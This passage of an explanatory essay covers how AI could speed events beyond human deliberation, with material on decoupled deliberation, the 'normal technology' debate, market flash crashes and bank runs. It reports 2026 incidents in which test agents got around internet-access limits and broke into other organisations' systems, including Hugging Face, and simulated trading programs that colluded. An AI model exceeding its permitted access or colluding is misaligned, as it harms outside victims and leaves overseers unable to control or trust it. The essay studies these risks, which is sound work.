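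Persuasion is also a way around a well-defended AI. Christiano points out that if the AI's goal is whatever Alice wants, Bob can change what she wants instead of defeating the AI, which will then faithfully pursue the new goal. Christiano doesn't think intent alignment solves this problem and isn't sure a clean solution exists.

He suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. Their AIs could go on dealing with each other, but Alice and Bob would learn nothing from each other. Reuniting would also be hard, because either might have decided to deceive the other. To rebuild trust, they could share detailed records of their time apart, or each join a new community whose origins both trust.

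Alternatively, they could agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation and not to race ahead. Dai responded that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but in 2021 he thought almost nobody was. Christiano expects decoupling to hurt people who are good at shouting matches or can afford a lot of advertising, and they may use those advantages to prevent it while they still can.

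### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano's proposal also removes a useful check on bad thinking. If people keep their resources however badly they think, nothing stops them from spending those resources badly. He imagines an Alice who never wants to consider what her resources are for, a Bob whose community has such poor habits of reasoning that it reaches insane conclusions, and a Charlie so careless that he eventually builds a misaligned AI or drives himself mad. Today all three would tend to lose influence to people who think better, but under decoupling they would keep it.

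He still favours decoupling but finds this scary. As a partial fix, he suggests keeping competition where it does little harm, for example between states trying to be good places to live. Society might also restrict what people can do with their resources until they reach a reasonably high standard of competence. Careful people could discipline themselves by looking for choices that would lose out in open competition and asking whether they still stand by them.

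Dai was much more pessimistic. He suggested that human deliberation may have come this far only because of competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or live as well as Europeans did. Without that pressure, he thought, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. He estimated that people would lose "easily >50%" of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. That estimate included losses from people being talked into bad ideas and then asking their AIs to make those ideas permanent.

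Christiano guessed about 20%, with 10 percentage points from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and 10 from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the losses from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones, so on his numbers it would reduce the total by about five percentage points.

These estimates are guesses, but even the lower one is large. In his AXRP interview the same year, Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10% to 20% of human potential. He told Dai that bad deliberation was comparably important to AI alignment and received perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment. So Christiano, who proposed decoupling, expected bad deliberation to do roughly as much harm as misaligned AI.

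They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently on a wide scale. He said violence and insecure property seem to be essential to many scenarios where they do, whereas the decoupled world he had in mind would have secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone. Dai said he wasn't claiming direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. But he pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding already under way in universities, in local politics, and among friends who were convinced that the 2020 US election was stolen. He asked what mechanism Christiano expected to bring nearly everyone back to their senses.

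The mechanism matters less if people can still change their minds. Christiano thought the main cause of the easy losses would be people locking in a poor view too early, and he called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Otherwise, an obedient AI could follow its owner's instruction to protect her current opinions forever, which would make the time she gained from decoupling useless.

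Another comment on the proposal pointed out that people now argue and reason partly to win status, allies and mates. If AI takes over much of the competition for these things, people may lose some of their motive to deliberate.

### A fair bargain that doesn't keep

Alice and Bob have the best chance of a fair bargain before either knows who will be more powerful. In an illustrative example, each has an even chance of ending up with 90% of their combined resources, with the other getting 10%. Each values resources by the square root of their share, so extra resources matter less to someone who already has a lot. Sharing equally is worth about 0.71 to each of them, while the gamble is worth only 0.63 on average, so both prefer to share before they know the outcome. Once Alice knows she has won, her 90% is worth 0.95 to her, and sharing equally would be a sacrifice.

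Christiano accepts that decoupling doesn't solve this problem. Alice and Bob negotiate at human speed while their AIs compete as fast as they can, so the result may be clear before they have agreed on anything. They could rush to a precise settlement, but that would cut short the deliberation they wanted.

His main suggestion is a quick, minimal agreement. Both sides could promise not to learn the result until they had negotiated something better. Or they could agree that, long after the competition, the winner will predict very accurately what deal they would have made if neither had ever seen the result, and divide the resources that way. He also describes a scheme in which the winner simulates a world where the other side won and negotiates with the simulated rival. If the winner does this carefully enough, neither side can tell whether it really won or is in the other's simulation. He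 calls these ideas weird and says he has no real account of how to cope with the problem.

The promise to stay ignorant is the simplest of these, but it makes oversight harder. Alice can't easily supervise a war while avoiding news of who is winning it. Someone also has to hold the winner to the agreement, although the AIs might do this if both owners had told them to at the start.

In the same discussion, a reader asked whether biological humans could deliberate quickly enough to finish before the race to settle space began. Christiano agreed that they were slow. He had been imagining that they would have ten years or more to think, perhaps up to a generation, but said that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess was that many people would take years or decades to decide, protected by earlier agreements that limited how much they lost by being slow. He expected those agreements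 to be "reached at high speed", and he didn't think even this best guess was very likely. He was more worried about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before anyone left the solar system. Before people could have years to think, they might therefore have to agree, at the pace of the competition, on how to protect slow thinkers and control those technologies.

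## Will events move faster than people can follow?

How much people need decoupling, or other ways to protect their thinking time, depends on how much AI speeds up events. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect far less acceleration than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will set the pace of change, as happened with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal despite their large effects.

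### From a better model to a changed world

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people tend to group together as "AI progress". *Methods* are techniques and models, such as the large language model. *Applications* are products that use a method for a particular job. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of such decisions through society. A company may improve its methods in a month, but most of the benefits and harms come from applications and adoption, which have their own delays.

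Electricity shows how long the delays can be. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying existing factories. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers, all of which they had to learn by experiment.

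Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because testers struggle to foresee how more complex models will fail. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already recognised. In hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

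AI also learns slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data for improving the cars, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Drug trials and experiments with economic policy are slow for the same reason. Another limit is that much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, where no AI can read it.

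If this is right, asymmetric acceleration will be mild in most of the economy. A parliament that is three years behind a technology has plenty of time if the technology takes 30 years to spread.

But the speed of diffusion is an average across society, and a contest needs only two participants. The battery makers could have their morning of lithium deals while every other firm in the country was still using spreadsheets. Signing a contract also doesn't require a new factory or a safety trial. So slow diffusion means that society as a whole will probably have time to adjust, but it is much weaker evidence that the leading firms or states will have time to respond to each other.

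### Do races and slow thinking matter as much as critics fear?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe competition to cut corners on safety as an old problem, seen in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation. In their account, companies race when someone else pays for the accidents, and stop once regulators make them bear the cost. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

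This is good evidence against the idea that careful firms always lose. It applies less well to the battery makers, because the first firm's AI has no accident. The AI does exactly what the firm's managers want, and the harm falls on a rival that no safety regulator has a duty to protect. Regulation also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators have been slow to deal with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. Nobody thinks social media spread at superhuman speed, but in a July 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with its effects.

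They also doubt that slow human thinking is much of a handicap. Few real tasks need superhuman reactions, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people control the rest. This seems true of tasks taken one at a time. Running a battery company doesn't require split-second decisions, and the managers had to hurry only because their rival set a ten o'clock deadline.

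Like the people who worry about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve everything an AI does usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Critch's example of impatient boards illustrates the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, actions that people can reverse, and automatic stops. Most of these take less of the overseer's time than approving each action, but monitoring helps only if a person responds before the damage is done.

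### What the measurements show

Several people and organisations have tried to measure how fast AI is spreading and how much it speeds up its own development. The oldest figure below comes from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and the newest come from the second half of 2026. The AI company Anthropic measured how much of its AI research its model, Claude, leads under human supervision, and looked at whether its research had become faster overall.

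| Measure | Measured by | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults using generative AI | Study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor | August 2024 | 40% of adults, but 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours |
| US firms using AI | US Census Bureau | November 2025, July 2026 | 18%, then 22% |
| AI research led by Claude at Anthropic | Anthropic | February 2026, August 2026 | Under 1%, then 26% |
| Overall pace of research at Anthropic | Anthropic | 2026 | No sustained doubling |

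The share of firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031, but adoption rarely follows a straight line. The share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, since a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole purchasing department or occasionally asks a chatbot to write an email. That difference can be large. In 2024, 40% of adults used AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours.

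Anthropic's 26% looks like a different world. It is a company's report about itself, and the company used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat it cautiously. Even if it is exactly right, however, it is consistent with research that hasn't doubled in speed. Suppose that AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. If the tasks have to follow one another, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

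1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 26%, research becomes about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would need a share of 50%, and the tenfold acceleration in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century would need 90%. These speedups are upper limits for work done in sequence, because AI's share takes some time and people have to check it. A laboratory that used AI to run more projects at once could gain more.

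By the same formula, automating the first 26% of the work saves about a quarter of the time, but going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. A research group could therefore automate most of its work without seeming to speed up much, then speed up sharply as it automated the rest. Whether that happens depends on how hard the last part is to automate.

In the *Persuasion* interview, Narayanan divides most thinking work into three parts that each take about a third of the time: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and answering for it. He expects the last part to stay with people. In software, where AI has spread fastest, he says AI now writes most of the code but the number of employed engineers is still growing. If AI did the middle third instantly, the whole job would go at most 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan says the real gain is smaller because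 the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved.

If he is right, AI gives people *more* time to decide, at least in this kind of work. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, wondered whether this was only a stage in the technology's development, and whether companies built around AI from the start might replace some of the human judgment too. The technology doesn't force firms to spend less time deciding and checking, but competition pushes them to, because a firm that spends two-thirds of its time on these tasks is vulnerable to a rival that spends less.

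The evidence on whether AI can do research is mixed. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, *At a glance*, lists an August 2026 piece on two such case studies, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops through which AI might speed up its own development are not yet self-sustaining, which means roughly that AI is helping to build better AI, but the process would not keep accelerating on its own.

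The sceptics have also changed their view a little. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They criticised the claim because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google had not released the code or the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

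In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also said they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a system, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still thought most of their distinctive claims had held up.

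According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan once said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he was still expecting decades.

### Faster responses, and whether steering matters

Grace, Young and Hart list five counterarguments to their own argument from speed. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Impacts doubts that AI will clearly accelerate progress much more than other technologies.

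AI will probably also help people detect risks and respond to them faster. This reduces the process time in the decision-window arithmetic, but a rival's AI can still bring the deadline forward by more than the time saved. The counterargument is therefore strongest where people used to lose most of their time finding out what was happening, and weak where they knew straight away and needed the time to argue.

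Another of the five counterarguments is that we don't know how much intentional steering has contributed to civilisation's survival. People did not plan the industrial revolution, yet they survived it. If survival has depended mostly on luck, or on millions of small, uncoordinated adjustments, then losing the chance to steer may do less harm than it seems.

The historical record can't settle this, because everyone who studies it belongs to a civilisation that survived. It contains no failures to compare with. The small adjustments take time too, because a firm or a town has to suffer some harm before it can learn from it. This counterargument is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because regulators deliberately steered the industries in their examples of races that ended, meatpacking and aviation. A sceptic can't easily argue both that institutions will cope with AI as they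 coped before and that steering never mattered much.

AI Impacts also notes that the argument from speed seems to support worrying about a wide range of technologies. The telegraph and the railway both made events move faster, and worrying about them for that reason would mostly have been a mistake. This is a fair objection to the general argument. The narrower version about rivals applies only when one side can make a move that the other can't answer in time, which the railway rarely made possible in peacetime.

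The remaining counterargument is that predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity requires a high standard of proof. Few would disagree, and neither the adoption figures nor Anthropic's come close to meeting it. But the claim that a board can lose the time to make a good decision doesn't depend on human extinction, and it needs much less evidence.

### How quickly people noticed the agent incidents of 2026

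In 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. There are dates for when these incidents happened and when people noticed them, which most discussions of speed lack.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, and from the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

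| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | About 45 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation | 14 before |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it was affected | 5 after |
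| 19 July | OpenAI starts investigating the activity inside its own network | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 after |

OpenAI did not understand what had happened until a week after the attack ended. Detecting and understanding the attack took longer than the attack itself, so the decision window left OpenAI no time for thought. Even much faster deliberation would not have let its managers act before the attack was over.

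The June alert was a different kind of failure, because events were moving slowly enough for people to follow. Staff were warned two weeks before the attack began, and they decided to carry on. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. A longer discussion on 27 June might have ended differently, but staff seem to have had trouble recognising what the alert meant, and more time doesn't necessarily fix that.

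Hugging Face did better. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents had detected and stopped the activity, and had begun to reconstruct what had happened, before the two companies connected the incident to OpenAI. This gives some support to the view that AI speeds up the response as well as the threat. However, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when the team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. The team used open-source models that it ran itself. The speed of a defender's response can therefore be limited by the AI it is able to use.

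Other incidents took longer to come to light. An Australian government portal was breached on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay covers both detecting the breach and notifying the government, so not all of it was slow detection. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A setup error had left its test systems open to the internet. The company found the break-ins only after going through 141,006 test runs, according to *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times.

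These lags probably understate the problem, because they can be measured only for incidents that someone has discovered. The evidence that OpenAI failed for a week to connect the attack to its own agents also comes largely from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

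The incidents are poor evidence about obedient AI. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the agents got around the limits on their internet access. A corrigible agent would presumably have stayed within those limits, or at least told its overseer the truth when asked, and OpenAI would have known much sooner. This would not have helped Hugging Face, because an agent that obeys an attacker will hide from the victim if told to. The victim then depends entirely on its own monitoring, as Hugging Face did. When obedient systems compete, each overseer knows what its own AI is doing but has to detect what the other one is doing.

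Kapoor and Narayanan read the incidents as support for gradual change. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reacted fiercely, and OpenAI paused some of its work on new models as a result. In this respect the world did get a warning and some time to use it. But OpenAI also got a warning on 27 June, which was useful only to the extent that someone acted on it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, another sceptical essay, published in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition.

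### Where something slows events down, and where nothing does

In medicine, law and transport, AI speeds up the thinking and paperwork, but the steps around them are much slower. An AI may suggest a new drug in an afternoon, but the trials still take years, and after that hospitals have to change how they work. People will therefore often have years to make decisions about AI in these fields. They may waste that time, as legislators did with social media, but pressure from rivals with obedient AI won't be the reason.

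Fewer things slow AI research down. The work happens on computers inside one company, so it doesn't depend on customers adopting anything, and a dangerous system may cause trouble before it has any users. People still choose the problems and check the results, which slows the work and probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's 26% and its unchanged order of magnitude of speed. That will remain true only as long as the companies keep people in those roles.

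Commercial deals have almost no built-in delay. Contract law, bank transfers and email already work fast enough for two AI systems to settle a ten-year supply agreement within minutes. The main delay is whatever human approval each side chooses to keep, and a firm is tempted to give that up when its rival has. Deals that depend on new mines or power stations take longer to carry out, but the commitment may be hard to undo long before work begins.

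Cyberattacks are the clearest case where slow adoption offers no protection, as Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in their newsletter. Attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology, but defenders usually can't avoid it. A hospital has to choose a security tool, pay for it, install it and train its staff, so the delays that protect society from sudden economic change leave it more exposed to cyberattacks.

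Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Defenders therefore have a few months to prepare for a new ability before it becomes widely available, and perhaps hours or days to respond to a particular attack. A few months may be enough if defenders get the new models first and use them to find and repair weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI often favours defenders for this reason, though by September 2026 they considered it plausible that more capable agents would change this.

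Herd's secret attacker, who orders an AGI to build weapons and take over, would also skip the slow process of adoption. But the attacker would still have to build factories, which takes time and is hard to hide, unless AI finds a weapon that doesn't need them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about physical limits is somewhat reassuring here, but they say their 2025 essay leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and distinct pressures. Their case for slow change therefore doesn't cover Critch's flash war, in which the two governments already have the weapons and have connected them to the machines.

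## What market crashes at machine speed show

Financial markets lost most of their built-in delays before AI agents existed. Programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds, and exchanges record them all, so investigators can reconstruct events that happened too fast for anyone to think. The best-known case is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. In a flash crash, interacting automated orders make prices fall and recover within minutes.

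### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, selling had pushed the Dow Jones share index down about 2.5% amid bad news about European debt. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by the afternoon.

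At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The company set the program to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual orders with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

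Volume counts every change of hands, so it can rise without any new demand. This makes a rule based on volume less cautious than it sounds, even though a busy market can usually absorb more sales. Suppose long-term investors buy 1,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 90 in the next. If fast traders also pass the same 1,000 contracts among themselves nine times, volume rises to 10,000 and the program sells 900, although nobody new wants to own any.

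High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts the fund sold and then began to sell them. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
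| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically halts E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to normal |

The fall spread to shares because some traders bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares at the same time. The Dow was 3.9% below the previous day's close at 2:40 and 9.2% below it a few minutes later, according to preliminary slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

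The five-second halt came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market. The safeguard stops trading when a cascade of automatic orders is about to push the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market reopened with an auction. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why prices are collapsing, so if the halt caused the recovery, it did so by letting offers to buy build up.

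Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, were less sure that the trading halt ended the crash. They found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the same index had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover straight afterwards. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and come back once they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and allow that the halt may have been necessary even if it wasn't enough by itself.

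### The programs followed their orders

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. According to a New York Times summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said its markets functioned properly all day. It also said the sale was a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume.

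In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 E-Mini accounts. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and measured, second by second, how those traders' holdings moved with prices on the three days before the crash. The relationship was the same during the crash, so these firms were trading as usual.

But they normally limited how much they held. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the halt, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups of intermediaries could hold less than a fifth of that, and they had no obligation to hold any.

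In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. They were more careful about cause in the published paper, because holdings and prices affect each other.

The fund's program was corrigible in the sense that the company could presumably have switched it off, but it had no information about what the company wanted beyond selling at a certain rate. An intent-aligned system would probably have detected that buyers were disappearing and either slowed down or asked the company what to do. That would have saved the company money and might have prevented the crash.

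The high-frequency traders' programs sold their contracts as the market fell, which was in each firm's interest whatever other firms did. A more capable program that understood its owner perfectly would have sold too, perhaps sooner. Better alignment might therefore have removed the trigger but not the chain reaction of selling that followed.

The fund's program, the apparent trigger of the crash, had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at more than twice the earlier pace, while prices were rising. Once buyers had returned, a large, fast sale was evidently not enough to bring the market down.

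### The argument over who started it

In April 2015 police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London, for *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost none of them resulted in a trade. On the day of the crash these orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-Minis. He cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall.

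Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers on the day of the 2010 flash crash. He avoided prison in 2020. *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported that Sarao, once supposed to be a criminal mastermind, had been found living with his parents in a bedroom full of stuffed animals.

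Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They examined E-Mini orders to the millisecond and found almost no connection between sell orders placed as far from the market price as his and later price movements. They thought the fund's sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the crash. They couldn't rule out that some programs were watching for such orders and that the orders frightened other traders away. Sarao's admission doesn't resolve the question, because he made it in a settlement and had no special knowledge of how other people's programs reacted.

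The fund explanation is also open to doubt. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. But few of those trades can have been as large, because CFTC and SEC staff counted only two single-day E-Mini sales of equal or greater size in the preceding 12 months.

The fall lasted less than five minutes, but the official explanation took nearly five months to appear, and experts were still arguing about the cause years later. Someone watching at 2:43 had no chance of working out the cause while there was still time to decide what to do.

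### Stopping alone and stopping together

Some people did get time to think that afternoon, and this made things worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. They had to work out whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had already lost, and whether exchanges might cancel some trades and leave it with shares it didn't want. Some also feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

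Many firms withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares. With so few buyers left, some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

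Each firm's pause was sensible and involved a human, but it left fewer buyers for those still trading. The exchange's halt worked differently because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time. If other systems keep running, an overseer who pauses an obedient one to think may likewise make matters worse for everyone, including the overseer's own firm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

According to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, the American trading firm Knight Capital had installed new software on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, a setting meant to switch on the new software instead switched on an old, unused program on that server. The old program didn't register when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

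Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, while its staff looked for the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program on those servers too. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

The fault at Knight was inside one firm, where a program was doing something its owner had never wanted. Switching off the right software would have ended it. Knight's staff had about ten times as long to respond as anyone had during the steepest part of the 2010 crash, and they spent all of it trying to understand the problem. An intent-aligned system would have helped Knight a great deal, because it could have explained what it was doing or stopped by itself.

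### A bank run by phone and app

A crisis can leave too little time to decide even when people make every move themselves. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold investments at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. According to the US Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its customers took about ten days to withdraw less than $17 billion.

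The customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and could spread a warning in minutes. Most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit, so anyone who waited while others withdrew risked a large loss. Customers moved their money by phone or computer. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the speed of the withdrawals on this close-knit group of depositors as well as on social media and technology, so the apps were only part of the cause.

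The bank could not respond that fast. It might have borrowed from the Federal Reserve, but it first had to transfer investments as security, and it had not prepared to do so quickly. This was asymmetric acceleration, even though no AI was acting against the bank. The weekend then gave the authorities the time the bank had lacked. They closed the bank on a Friday, nobody could withdraw money for two days, and on Sunday they announced that all depositors would get their money back.

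### AI trading agents

Most evidence about AI agents in markets comes from surveys or simulations. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that AI-run investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed funds took more than a year, but this faster turnover is not evidence that AI-run funds cause crashes.

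The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. Regulators may not yet be able to tell which trades AI agents made, so the lack of known crashes caused by these agents is only mildly reassuring.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira put language models into a simulated stock market and gave each one a strategy, such as buying shares that looked cheap or following price trends. The models followed their instructions, but the market still produced bubbles. He warned that similar prompts could make many agents act alike. The experiment is the closest parallel to the problem of obedient AI, because it shows that a market can go wrong even when the traders do what their overseers ask.

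In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let simple learning programs trade for profit in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another, which raised their profits at other traders' expense. Each program may have served its owner well, although no owner had asked for collusion.

Hansen and Lee reached a more hopeful result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, in which people copy earlier traders and ignore their own information. Language models herded less than human professionals had. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models could herd when herding was profitable. The risk therefore depends partly on their owners' instructions, and competing firms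 have an obvious reason to ask for profit.

These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it would occur in a real market with human traders, trading limits and regulators. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they profit from periods of stress and act to make such periods more likely. It presented this as a risk to watch for, not something it had seen.

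### How far the comparison goes

Prices recovered so quickly on 6 May partly because a falling market attracts buyers. The companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 2:50 as they had been at 2:40, so anyone who trusted the data could make money by buying. Something similar happened with US government bonds on 15 October 2014, when yields fell 8% in roughly six minutes and quickly rebounded, according to Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015). Silicon Valley Bank did not recover, because the withdrawals themselves destroyed it.

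Wars resemble the bank more than the share market. When a share price falls too far, someone has a motive to push it up again, but an attack that goes too far usually gives the other side a reason to strike back. This can happen even when the attack was a response to a false alarm, because it still killed people.

Markets also have an operator with power over every trader. The Chicago exchange halted trading in the E-Mini without asking Waddell & Reed or any other trader. No body can halt two armies this way. The United Nations Security Council can order a ceasefire, but it can't directly stop the fighting.

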